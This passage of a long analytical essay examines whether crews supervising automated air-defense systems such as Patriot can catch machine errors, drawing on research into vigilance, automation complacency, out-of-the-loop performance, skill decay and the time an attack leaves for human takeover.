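The biggest difference between the experiments and a missile crew's watch is how often anything happens. Researchers need at least two signals in a period to calculate a percentage, and typical experiments have about 30 an hour. A crew may go through an entire deployment without one. The psychologist Harry Jerison recalled discussing a similar problem, that people made too few false alarms to analyze, with Donald Norman, another psychologist. Norman thought researchers should change their experiments to produce more false alarms. Jerison objected that this might remove the features that made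 the task a test of sustained attention. Klein and Feltmate recommend that different researchers make different compromises, because realistic methods are usually hard to control.

Industrial inspection offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. In the 1970s, researchers applied signal detection theory in about 30 further studies of vigilance, around half of them industrial. John Swets, one of the theory's developers, reviewed them in 1977 and found that people consistently became stricter over time about what they reported. Sensitivity fell less often, by around 20% when it did. Inspectors are closer to missile crews than student volunteers are, but they usually see far more faults than crews see real threats.

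It may also be hard to tell when an operator has stopped paying attention. *Visual Search Performance During Simulated Radar Observation With and Without a Sweepline*, a US government study of air traffic control displays, found no relationship between how actively people scanned the screen and how well they performed. For an officer supervising a weapon's crew, seeing an operator's eyes move over the console is therefore weak evidence that the operator is paying attention.

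The evidence for Patriot crews is mostly Hawley's experience. He writes that staying vigilant is hard mental work and can be stressful, and that it is unrealistic to expect people who monitor automated systems to be highly vigilant. His team never finished the simulator that might have measured how a crew's attention changes over a shift, so how much attention declines at a Patriot console remains uncertain.

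### When the machine does the detecting

Mackworth's participants had to notice the signal themselves, but in an air defense system the radar and computer do that. A track also stays on the screen, while a skipped step of Mackworth's clock hand was gone in a second. Much of the decline in detection occurs because signals are brief. In one sweeping-clock experiment that Teichner analyzed, detection losses were very large when the pause was shortest and mostly modest when it lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline at all when signals remain visible.

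An operator is therefore unlikely to overlook a track just because the shift has been long. The signal the operator must detect is now a machine error, such as a friendly aircraft labeled hostile, which may look no different from a correct label. Recognizing the error depends less on eyesight than on comparing the label with a radio report or a flight route. The track may stay on the screen for minutes, but in automatic mode the crew can stop a launch only during the review period, which their own settings may have reduced to zero.

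Errors may also be extremely rare. Suppose the computer makes one serious error in 100,000 decisions and an operator can recognize such errors with a d′ of 3. An operator who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would, by the formula above, catch only about 1% of the computer's errors. Even if letting an error through were a thousand times as bad as a needless veto, an operator using the best criterion would catch only about half. The figures are invented, but they show that even a fully attentive operator could let many errors pass. Operators also tend to check a reliable machine less than they should, which makes the problem worse.

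An operator who is reluctant to act may, like a distracted one, let an attacker through in semi-automatic mode or let the system fire at a friendly aircraft in automatic mode.

An obvious way to keep watchers alert is to give them more errors to catch. People often suggest adding artificial signals, and test targets can provide these without disturbing the automation. Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She preferred alarms, with further alarms to show when the first ones had failed, although she recognized that too many flashing red lights would confuse people. Audible alarms have an advantage because people generally detect sounds more reliably than visual signals and keep doing so for longer. But an alarm can only report conditions that its designer anticipated, and a mislabeled track may not trigger one because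 the computer has no data showing that the label is wrong.

An alarm that works solves the easier part of Vane's problem, which is getting the operator's attention back. Mackworth's telephone call suggests that an interruption can do this quickly. But the operator also has to know things the alarm doesn't supply, such as which aircraft are expected, what other units have reported and what the computer has been doing. Vane allowed his crews a minute to build up this kind of knowledge, while Bainbridge's plant operators came in up to half an hour early to do it.

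## Relying on a system that is usually right

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual risk of failure warrants, usually because it has been reliable. An operator who is rested, alert and ten minutes into a shift may still not check the computer's decision, because it has been right every time before. The vigilance decrement comes with time on watch, whereas complacency depends more on what the operator has learned to expect from the machine and how many other things need attention.

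*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that relying too much on automation leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. If the computer at a Patriot console labels a friendly aircraft hostile, that label could cause either error. An operator in semi-automatic mode makes an error of commission by pressing the engage switch, while an operator in automatic mode makes an error of omission by letting the launch go ahead.

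### Steady reliability and missed failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, 40 people worked through four half-hour sessions of a simplified flight simulation. They had to keep a moving marker on target by hand and manage the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which they were supposed to catch.

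For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 56% or 87.5%. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. Overall, they detected about 33% of them, compared with 82% for participants whose routine varied.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was steady or varied. Time on watch alone therefore can't explain the misses, because it should have made these people miss failures too. More likely, people with several tasks shifted their attention away from the one the automation seemed to be handling. A missile crew also has other tasks, such as answering the radio and tracking the state of the launchers.

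The experiment compared steady with changing reliability, so it does not by itself show that people check a machine less when it is more reliable. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested that more directly and found that people became worse at detecting failures as reliability rose. Even the more reliable routine in the 1993 experiment missed one malfunction in eight, which would be intolerable in a weapon. Crews who see far fewer failures probably have even less reason to expect one.

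Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that instructions did not prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a decision aid even when other evidence contradicts it, and that this bias affected teams as well as individuals.

In a simulator study that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots received a false message warning of an engine fire while their other instruments showed a normal engine. Almost all of them shut the engine down, and many later remembered supporting signs of fire that had never appeared. A second crew member who asks "are you sure?" may therefore get a confident but wrong answer.

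People can know a system's limits and still stop watching it. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving system. In an email that Kahn and colleagues quote, he admitted that he had become so comfortable with Autopilot that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

### When checking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Checking takes time from other work, so an operator should check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one. Even an operator who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures while looking elsewhere. A researcher therefore has to work out how often the operator should have checked before concluding that the operator was complacent.

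A simple calculation shows what this involves. Suppose that each check costs c, faults begin at an average rate of f per minute, and each fault costs k for every minute until the operator finds it. An operator who checks every T minutes will find a fault after T/2 minutes on average. As long as faults are rare, the total cost per minute is

c/T + fkT/2,

which is lowest when

T = √(2c / fk).

If c is 1, k is 10 and a fault occurs once every 500 minutes, the operator should check every 10 minutes. If the machine becomes 100 times more reliable, so that a fault occurs once every 50,000 minutes, the best interval rises to 100 minutes.

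| Interval between checks | Checking cost per minute | Fault cost per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 100 minutes | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 minutes | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.101 |

If a machine that an operator checks every 10 minutes becomes 100 times more reliable, the best interval between checks grows only tenfold, to 100 minutes, and the operator then takes 50 minutes on average to find a fault. Continuing to check every 10 minutes would waste effort, and checking every 1,000 minutes would be just as bad. The best interval also depends on the harm a fault does. If each minute of an undetected fault were 10,000 times more harmful, the operator should check the more reliable machine every minute.

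*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, by Nasim Bagheri and Greg Jamieson, presents a cost model for the same kind of flight simulation. In the model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on the automation's reliability. When Bagheri and Jamieson applied it to earlier data, they found that people with steady, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than they could have. This apparent complacency may have been partly because people were still learning how to divide their attention, since they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

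Whether reliability should change the rate of checking depends on how losses arise. If errors must be caught by a deadline, for example, the best rate can be the same across a wide range of reliabilities. Suppose errors occur at a rate of f per minute, and an operator must catch each one within D minutes or not at all. A missed error causes a loss of L, and the effort of each check counts as a loss of c. Checking every D minutes catches every error and gives a loss of c/D per minute, while never checking gives a loss of fL per minute. Any interval longer than D gives a weighted average of those two losses, so one of the extremes is always best. Greater reliability therefore doesn't change the best rate until errors are so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile.

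A Patriot crew in automatic mode has such a deadline. The review period lasts at most 30 seconds, and a check is useless after the missile has hit. If the computer made one serious error in 50,000 minutes, a crew would have to check every half-minute for about 35 days, around the clock, to catch one error on average. Saving an aircrew would justify that effort, but few people could keep it up. The crew can reduce the work by checking only tracks that the computer may soon engage. On a quiet day there should be few of these, so Moray and Inagaki's objection does little to justify skipping them. In a mass attack, carefully checking every track could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

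Operators can also learn when to check. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who studies how people work with automation, noted in 2024 that most experiments, including his own, insert a fixed number of failures at random, so participants can learn only how often the automation fails. In the aviation and defense settings he had observed, reliability depended on the circumstances, and experienced operators could predict when they would need to step in. A Patriot operator who knows that the IFF equipment is broken or that jamming has begun has a similar reason to check more carefully.

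An experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) suggests that knowing how reliable an automated aid is helps people use it. Participants played soldiers who used an aid to identify other soldiers before shooting. The aid marked anyone it could not confirm as a friend as "unknown", but some of those soldiers were friends. Participants who had been told how reliable this label was relied on it more appropriately.

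### Does more automation make its failures worse?

Complacency concerns how often people check the automation. Researchers have also asked whether people who have handed over more of a task perform worse when the automation fails. They call such a decline the out-of-the-loop problem, because the operator no longer takes part in the cycle of seeing, deciding and acting.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task in which they had to choose between routes. Some decided everything themselves, while others had a computer adviser whose role ranged from giving recommendations to making the whole decision. The computer then failed, and everyone had to continue unaided. People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually. They had noticed the basic information about as well, but understood less of what it meant. These effects were smaller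 at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was the change from working through the problem to passively receiving an answer.

Later researchers compared systems by their degree of automation. According to slides published by NASA, this depends on which stages of the work the machine assists and how much it does at each. The stages are directing attention, assessing the situation, deciding, and acting. Switching Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic mode increases its degree of automation at the deciding stage.

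In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 studies that varied the degree of automation. As Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize the result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. Wickens called this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The losses were clearest where automation went beyond analyzing information and chose what to do.

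Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar boundary in a simulated battlefield, where people matched friendly units with enemy targets. Wrong advice on which pairing to choose did more harm than wrong information to base the choice on, but only when the automation was right 80% of the time. At 60% there was no clear difference, presumably because people had learned to doubt both kinds of help. A more reliable system can therefore make fewer errors but leave each one harder to correct.

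A more reliable computer may reduce total harm even if its operators catch a smaller share of its errors. In a hypothetical example, operators correct 60% of a computer's errors when it is wrong once in 100 decisions, but only 20% when it is wrong once in 1,000. In 100,000 decisions, the first system makes 1,000 errors, of which 400 get through. The second makes 100, of which 80 get through, a fifth as many. But a designer may assume that operators of the second system still catch 60% of errors, and so expect only 40 to get through, half the actual number.

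### The dispute over power-plant crews

Most of the 18 studies used simple tasks and people with little experience of them. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight licensed crews tested the plant's pressure-relief system, either by hand or with a computerized procedure system at three degrees of automation. During the work, a valve failed to close. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it will fall. The degree of automation had no measurable effect on workload or on how the crews handled the fault.

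Wickens and Onnasch had a stake in the argument because they had helped produce the criticized meta-analysis, but several of their objections are strong. Their main one is that the automation never failed. The faulty valve was part of the plant, and the procedure system kept working and may have helped crews find the fault. Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' own ratings of feeling out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern.

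The experiment was also small, with only eight crews. A comparison of two conditions with that many crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.15 times the standard deviation of the differences across crews, so the experiment could have missed a considerable loss. The small sample explains less well why situation awareness rose instead of falling, so the criticism of that result rests more on how awareness was measured. The valve faults were also little surprise, because every crew met one in each of its four runs.

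*The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning's reply, answers the objections and keeps their skeptical conclusion. Their doubts came from more than one experiment. In a response to another researcher, they wrote that 20 years of realistic simulator studies had shown such models to be of little use for predicting performance. Their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe four studies as a "road to disillusionment".

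Other research with experienced operators is inconclusive. In a 2005 experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman, 20 air traffic controllers used an aid that warned them of aircraft on conflicting paths. They did better with the aid than without it when it was reliable. They seemed to do worse with it when it was unreliable, but that difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.14). Accident records show that the problem can occur outside the laboratory. Of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron compiled in 2019, about 58% involved crews who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. But such a list can't show how often crews handled similar failures safely.

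The two positions are compatible if the effect depends on what fails and what else the operator is doing. Automation that works properly can free experts to understand the process better and deal with a broken valve. The same experts may do worse when the automation itself gives a wrong answer while they are busy with something else. In the nuclear experiment, the crews worked through a checklist with few competing demands. To test this, researchers would need to give enough trained crews a realistic set of tasks, let the automation fail without warning, and measure what the crews knew at that moment. They would also need to analyze the first failure separately, since the lumberjack effect should be strongest then and later failures are no longer a surprise.

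In air defense, a jammed launcher is like the broken valve, and a reliable computer may well help the crew deal with it. Labeling a friendly aircraft hostile is a failure of the automation itself, so the nuclear experiment gives little reassurance about it. The laboratory studies are closer to that case, although their participants had much less training than a missile crew.

### Evidence from military tasks

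Some small experiments on supervising several drones suggest the same. Cummings and Mitchell (2007) included a condition in which the computer acted unless the operator vetoed it, as in Patriot's automatic mode. Operators performed worse in that condition, particularly when plans had to change often, but only three people worked at each level of automation and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) had six people plan drone routes. More automation seemed to slow them when it was unreliable, but this could also have been chance (p = 0.16). Jamieson and Skraaning count this study against the lumberjack effect, although it had too few participants to be much evidence either way.

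Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and many received advice that supposedly came from a person or an AI system. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent the adviser was said to be and examined how much participants' reliance on the advice depended on their knowledge of AI.

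People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. People's choices also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to an automated system could make a new operator more likely to over-rely on it than no introduction would.

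That assumption is doubtful, because the participants were members of the public answering a survey. They had not worked with the system for months or seen it succeed hundreds of times, so the experiment measured willingness to take advice more than complacency. No one would die if they were wrong, and they had no commander or crewmate to consult.

An older finding seems to contradict much of this research. Bainbridge quoted a remark by H. Wallace Sinaiko (1972) that people left most assignment decisions to the computer when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. If people check automation less when they are busy, they would be expected to override it less often. Sinaiko had co-written a 1959 study on how heavy target loads affected human and automatic decision-makers, so the decisions were probably about assigning weapons to targets in air defense.

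In Sinaiko's study, the heavy load came from the automated task itself. A flood of targets would have drawn the operators' attention toward the automation, whereas Parasuraman's participants had other jobs that drew their attention away from it. Operators who override the computer are also not necessarily checking it well. Under pressure, they may step in because they feel responsible or doubt that the machine can keep up, and that doubt may have been justified for the computer of that period. Bainbridge's quotation does not include how often the operators' decisions were better than the computer's.

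A missile crew can face both kinds of load. On a quiet shift, operators busy with reports and equipment checks may leave the tracks to the computer, although this is when a "hostile" label most needs checking. In a heavy raid, they may start overriding the computer, even though its labels are most likely to be right then.

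## How unused skills decay, and how some are never learned

An operator who checks the computer's decision still needs the skill to judge it, and to do the work if the computer is wrong. Skill decay is the loss of a trained ability through lack of practice. It can affect manual skills, such as flying an aircraft, and cognitive skills, such as identifying a track, diagnosing a fault or planning the next move. Later crews may also lack knowledge that earlier crews had, because they have only watched the machine.

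Bainbridge explains that a practiced operator knows what an adjustment will do and can act without waiting for the result. An operator who has lost this manual skill must wait after each adjustment, and if a reading then looks wrong, cannot easily tell whether the plant or the adjustment is at fault. Correcting bad adjustments also adds work when the operator is already busy.

Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. Bainbridge adds that people develop knowledge of how a process behaves only by using it and finding out whether it worked. Classroom theory without practical exercises is a poor substitute, because trainees have no framework that gives it meaning and do not learn to recall it when the job requires it.

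### How fast skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from experiments in which people learned a task, went without practice and then took a test. It measured the loss as d, the change in the average score divided by the spread of scores. The average d was −0.95, which means that after the gap the average person did about as well as someone at the 17th percentile when training ended.

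Skill decayed more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (−1.15 against −0.75). Accuracy also fell much further than speed (−1.00 against −0.32), so an operator who is out of practice may decide almost as quickly as before but make more mistakes. Both results are worrying for a missile crew, whose console work is mostly cognitive and depends on accuracy.

However, 88% of the results came from laboratories. Arthur and colleagues also pooled gaps of all lengths in these comparisons, so physical tasks may have done better partly because researchers tested them after shorter gaps. They excluded studies in which people rehearsed the task in their heads, and such rehearsal helps cognitive tasks most. A crew that talks through engagements between exercises may therefore lose less skill than the people in these studies did.

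The average loss did not grow steadily with time. It was larger after one to seven days (−1.01) than after one to three months (−0.65), probably because different studies used different tasks. For gaps of more than a year, the article's summary gives a loss of 1.4, but its detailed results give about 1.27, from only three data points. Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 in research on workplace training, and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

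A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), gives better estimates of the rate of decay. It covers 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. People who stopped practicing lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months on tests of accuracy, about 13 months on tests of speed, and about 11 months on tests that mixed the two.

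Even these figures may be too optimistic. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), an earlier version of the same research, points out that people relearn quickly once a test begins, so the average over several attempts, which is all that many researchers report, hides a poor first one. In 378 of Tatel's 1,352 results, people even seemed to have improved over the gap, although most of those gaps lasted a week or less. A poor first attempt at riding a bicycle usually does no harm, but the first chest compressions may decide whether a patient survives, and a missile crew may not get a second attempt.

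Some evidence comes from weapon crews. Tatel cites a 1999 study by Henik and colleagues in which skills such as operating a tank's gunner position or missile launcher declined without practice, and simple refresher exercises often failed to restore them. Extra training at the start can help. Arthur and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment in which people who kept practicing after they had mastered taking apart and reassembling a machine gun forgot less, though that task has little in common with judging a track.

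### Airline pilots and doctors

Pilots are a closer comparison because they supervise automation and must sometimes take over from it. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported that newly trained pilots who did not fly for four months kept most of their manual skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures, track their position and recognize abnormal situations.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who keep flying. They tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flight hours, most of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

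To test hand-flying skills, Casner and colleagues turned off the autopilot and the display that tells pilots which control movements to make. Only two of the 16 pilots ever practiced flying this way. Yet while approaching the airport area, they went off course in 1 of 48 assignments, strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude in 5, and missed their speed by more than 10 knots in 7. These results did not differ significantly from those with the autopilot on, although with only 16 pilots, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

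The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate by radio beacon without the computer. Nearly all of them could still operate the equipment, but seven were off by at least two nautical miles in judging where they had to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Three descended below the permitted minimum altitude. Only one pilot avoided all the serious navigation errors. The others had not kept checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

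Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the automatic warnings and introduced three instrument faults. The pilots almost always said that something was wrong but often did not work out what it was. Twelve of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters were correct. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 flew into a stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times. A missile crew might similarly notice that a track looks odd but be unable to tell whether the computer has mislabeled it.

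The experiment does not prove that automation caused these problems. Nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, and the experiment had no comparison group from less automated aircraft. Finding a position from beacons may also be harder than holding an altitude. But all 16 pilots said they had practiced beacon navigation a lot in their early training, and none had practiced it recently, so forgetting is a likely explanation.

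Watching the automation closely may preserve some of the skill. An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (r = 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following what the computer did on ordinary flights and so lost the skill. But they may simply have been less attentive in the simulator.

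Hand skills may be less durable than this experiment suggests. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe *Flying the Needles*, a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann of 126 randomly selected airline pilots. Recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well the pilots flew a precision approach by hand than total experience or time since flight school. This may not contradict Casner and colleagues, who counted only fairly large errors and might have missed a loss of finer control. But *Flying the Needles* compared different pilots rather than following the same ones over time, so the link with recent practice could have other causes, such as skilled pilots choosing to fly by hand more often.

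The medical evidence concerns a skill closer to a missile crew's, that of spotting something the automation would normally point out. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at several centers before and after the centers introduced AI that helps doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. According to Gan and Gan, doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after it, a drop of about a fifth.

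The doctors had kept doing colonoscopies, so a skill may weaken even in people who practice the surrounding task all the time. But the study was observational, and its result may not reflect a loss of skill. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before, or doctors may have put less effort into the later examinations. Gan and Gan propose introducing an automated checker to teams in random order and testing everyone without it at intervals, which would help separate these explanations.

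### How often would a crew have to practice?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an unused skill falls as

exp(−t/τ),

where t is the number of days since the last practice and τ is 180 days. The skill reaches 80% of its starting level when t is −180 × ln(0.8), or about 40 days. A crew that wants to stay above 80% must therefore practice about every 40 days. To stay above 90%, it must practice every 19 days. This assumes that each session fully restores the skill and that repeated practice does not slow later forgetting.

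The 2025 meta-analysis suggests somewhat slower decay. If people lose half their gain in accuracy in 6.5 months and the loss is exponential, τ is about 285 days, and the interval for staying above 80% rises to 64 days. If they instead lose the same amount each month, the interval is 79 days. But the analysis covers physical skills, and a crew's judgment may fade faster.

Gan and Gan use a similar decay rule in a model of people who check work alongside an automated checker:

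K′ = qK + u.

K is the crew's present capability, q is the share of it that remains in the next period, u is what practice and training add, and K′ is the capability in the next period. If nobody practices, u is zero and capability falls exponentially. With 30-day periods, a τ of 180 days gives a q of about 0.85, the value in Gan and Gan's main example.

Gan and Gan measure capability, K, using d′, which measures how well someone separates signals from non-signals. K is the square of a person's d′ when working unaided, minus the squared d′ of someone without the specific training. Losing 20% of K therefore does not mean catching 20% fewer errors. The table applies the 180-day decay to an operator who at first catches 90% of errors and wrongly objects to 5% of correct decisions. The figures are invented, apart from a few settings taken from Gan and Gan's example.

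| Days without practice | Capability left | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% |
| 40 | 80% | 84% |
| 90 | 61% | 74% |
| 180 | 37% | 57% |
| 365 | 13% | 31% |

Someone without the training would catch about 13%. The early losses are small and hard to notice. Gan and Gan calculate that even a test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases measures d′ too imprecisely to detect one period's decay. Few crews face that many realistic cases in an exercise.

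The model also shows why a plan to retrain after the automation fails is not enough. Let K* be the capability the crew needs, and suppose new training takes L periods to have any effect. If nothing else adds to the crew's capability in the meantime, it must start with at least

K = K* / q^(L−1).

In Gan and Gan's example, a crew keeps 90% of its capability from one period to the next, and training takes four periods to take effect. To avoid falling short before then, the crew must start with 1.372 times the capability it needs. With the 180-day decay and 30-day periods, it must start with about 1.65 times what it needs. If experienced people left the unit, the crew would keep less of its capability each period and would have to start with even more.

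Bainbridge's argument depends on operators losing practice when they are rarely needed. Gan and Gan add that an organization may choose to let their skill decline. As an automated checker improves, human skill prevents fewer additional errors while the checker is working, so an organization minimizing its total costs pays for less of that skill. In Gan and Gan's simulation, replacing a weaker checker with a stronger one raised error detection from 86.8% to 99.3% in normal operation. But when the checker first failed after a long spell without failures, people caught 21.5% of errors with the stronger checker, compared with 75.0% with the weaker one.

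The stronger checker was still better overall, with 8.8% of errors missed in the long run compared with 15.0%. That comparison assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. But an enemy who can jam a radar or disrupt a data link has good reason to attack during the outage, when the crew is least prepared. The model also assumes that people know when the checker has failed. A Patriot crew whose computer has mislabeled a friendly aircraft may not know that it needs to take over.

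### What later crews never learn

Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators. Casner's pilots resemble those operators because they had all learned to fly by hand without the autopilot. Casner and colleagues warn that their results may not hold if future pilots receive less of that training. A finding that experienced people retain a skill is weak evidence about successors who never mastered it.

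Studies of skill decay cannot detect skills that crews never learned, because they compare people with their own performance at the end of training. An operator who learned little and forgot none of it would show no decay. To find such gaps, researchers would have to give the same test to crews who trained at different times, and check that the test was still relevant to the newer crews' work.

The two losses also call for different remedies. Early research described by Tatel found that people need far fewer attempts to recover a forgotten motor skill than they needed to learn it. A short refresher course will probably fail if the crew never had the skill. Calling a supervisor may not help either. Bainbridge observed that a supervisor who has not reviewed the relevant knowledge or practiced the skill will be no more able to take over than the person watching the screen.

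Patriot crews are vulnerable to this kind of loss. If Hawley is right that the system drifted toward supervisory control, later operators had less manual work to learn from. This may explain the incomplete understanding of the system that soldiers ranked as their most harmful problem. However, they may instead have been poorly taught, and no comparison with earlier crews shows that understanding has declined.

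Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) raise the same concern about AI agents, software that carries out long tasks on its own. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that people who rely on agents may never develop the basic skills needed to supervise them. Their position paper doesn't measure how often this happens. Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI assistance affected how well people learned to use a programming library, but the effect depended on how they used the AI. People can therefore learn while using automation, though they have little opportunity to do so if it is designed so that they only approve its decisions.

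### Which lost skills still matter

Some lost skills are no longer worth having. An airline might reasonably decide that its pilots can forget beacon navigation if the aircraft has enough independent navigation computers. In Gan and Gan's model, the human skill required falls to zero if the remaining evidence is good enough on its own, and little or none may be needed if the decision can safely wait or outside experts can arrive in time. Gan and Gan see no general reason to maximize the share of work that people do.

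Their reasoning suggests a practical test, which is to ask whether other equipment, another unit or a delay would deal with a specific error or failure if the automation that normally handles it were wrong or unavailable. If nothing else would, and a practiced person could in the time available, the skill matters.

A Patriot operator's ability to calculate an intercept point fails this test, because nobody could do it fast enough to guide a missile. The ability to recognize that a track labeled hostile is probably a returning fighter passes whenever the computer lacks the information to tell, no other unit is sure to correct the label, and the crew has time to act. So does knowing where else to look for evidence when the IFF equipment is broken, for the same reason.

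The answers can change during a war. If a second radar or a reliable data link supplies the missing evidence, the crew may no longer need the skill, but they will need it again if the enemy jams the link. A unit should therefore apply the test to the equipment it can expect to have working during an attack.

Practicing a skill that fails the test may also be how people learn one that passes. The computer is better at labeling routine airliners, but an operator who has labeled hundreds of them by hand may find it easier to recognize an unusual one. Gan and Gan argue that simulations or other exercises can replace the routine work people used to learn from. They add that someone has to check, for each task, whether the exercises cover the same range of cases.

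## Whether a crew can take over in time

A crew that has kept up its skills can still fail to intervene because the attack is over too soon. The speed of the threat and the range of the radar determine how much time the crew has. How much time people need is harder to establish, and most measurements come from drivers taking over from automated cars.

### How much time an attack leaves

The clock starts when the radar detects the threat. The system needs a few seconds to form a track, and the crew must launch early enough for the interceptor to meet the threat at a safe distance. The crew can use whatever is left:

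time left = (detection range − intercept range) / threat speed − time to form a track − interceptor flight time.

Patriot's computer does a similar subtraction for each track when it works out the time left to launch.

The curve of the Earth limits how far away a warship's radar can see a missile flying just above the waves. The distance in kilometers is about 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in meters. A radar at 15 meters can see a missile at 5 meters from about 25 kilometers. Suppose the ship wants to hit the missile 8 kilometers away, a track takes 5 seconds to form, and the interceptor flies for 10 seconds. A missile at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, leaves the crew about 42 seconds. A missile at 900 meters per second leaves them about 4 seconds. It is three times as fast but leaves less than a tenth of the time,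 because tracking and interceptor flight still take 15 seconds.

Raising the radar to 30 meters would add 22 seconds against the slower missile and 7 against the faster one. A crew that uses all of its 42 seconds to think gives up the chance to fire early and, if it misses, fire again while the missile is still far off.

The table applies the formula to other threats. The ranges, tracking times and interceptor flight times are round figures for illustration and do not describe any real system's performance.

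| Threat and defense | Speed (m/s) | Detected at | Intercepted at | Tracking and interceptor flight | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile, ship's interceptor | 300 | 25 km | 8 km | 15 s | 42 s |
| Faster sea-skimming missile, ship's interceptor | 900 | 25 km | 8 km | 15 s | 4 s |
| Sea-skimming missile, ship's gun | 300 | 6 km | 1.5 km | 5 s | 10 s |
| Faster sea-skimming missile, ship's gun | 900 | 6 km | 1.5 km | 5 s | 0 s |
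| Ballistic missile with a 300 km range, Patriot | 1,700 | 100 km | 20 km | 20 s | 27 s |
| Ballistic missile with a 1,000 km range, Patriot | 3,000 | 100 km | 20 km | 20 s | 7 s |
| Slow attack drone, missile battery | 50 | 20 km | 5 km | 20 s | 280 s |

The gun in the table represents weapons such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as their last defense. Its range is short, so its crew has less time to take over than an interceptor's crew would have against the same missile.

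A ballistic missile or mortar bomb that is launched at 45 degrees and flies a distance R has a speed of about √(gR) and a flight time of about √(2R/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. These estimates ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth. A ballistic missile with a range of 300 kilometers is in the air for about four minutes. Satellites can warn a Patriot crew of the launch early in the flight, but the crew cannot judge a track until its own radar has one.

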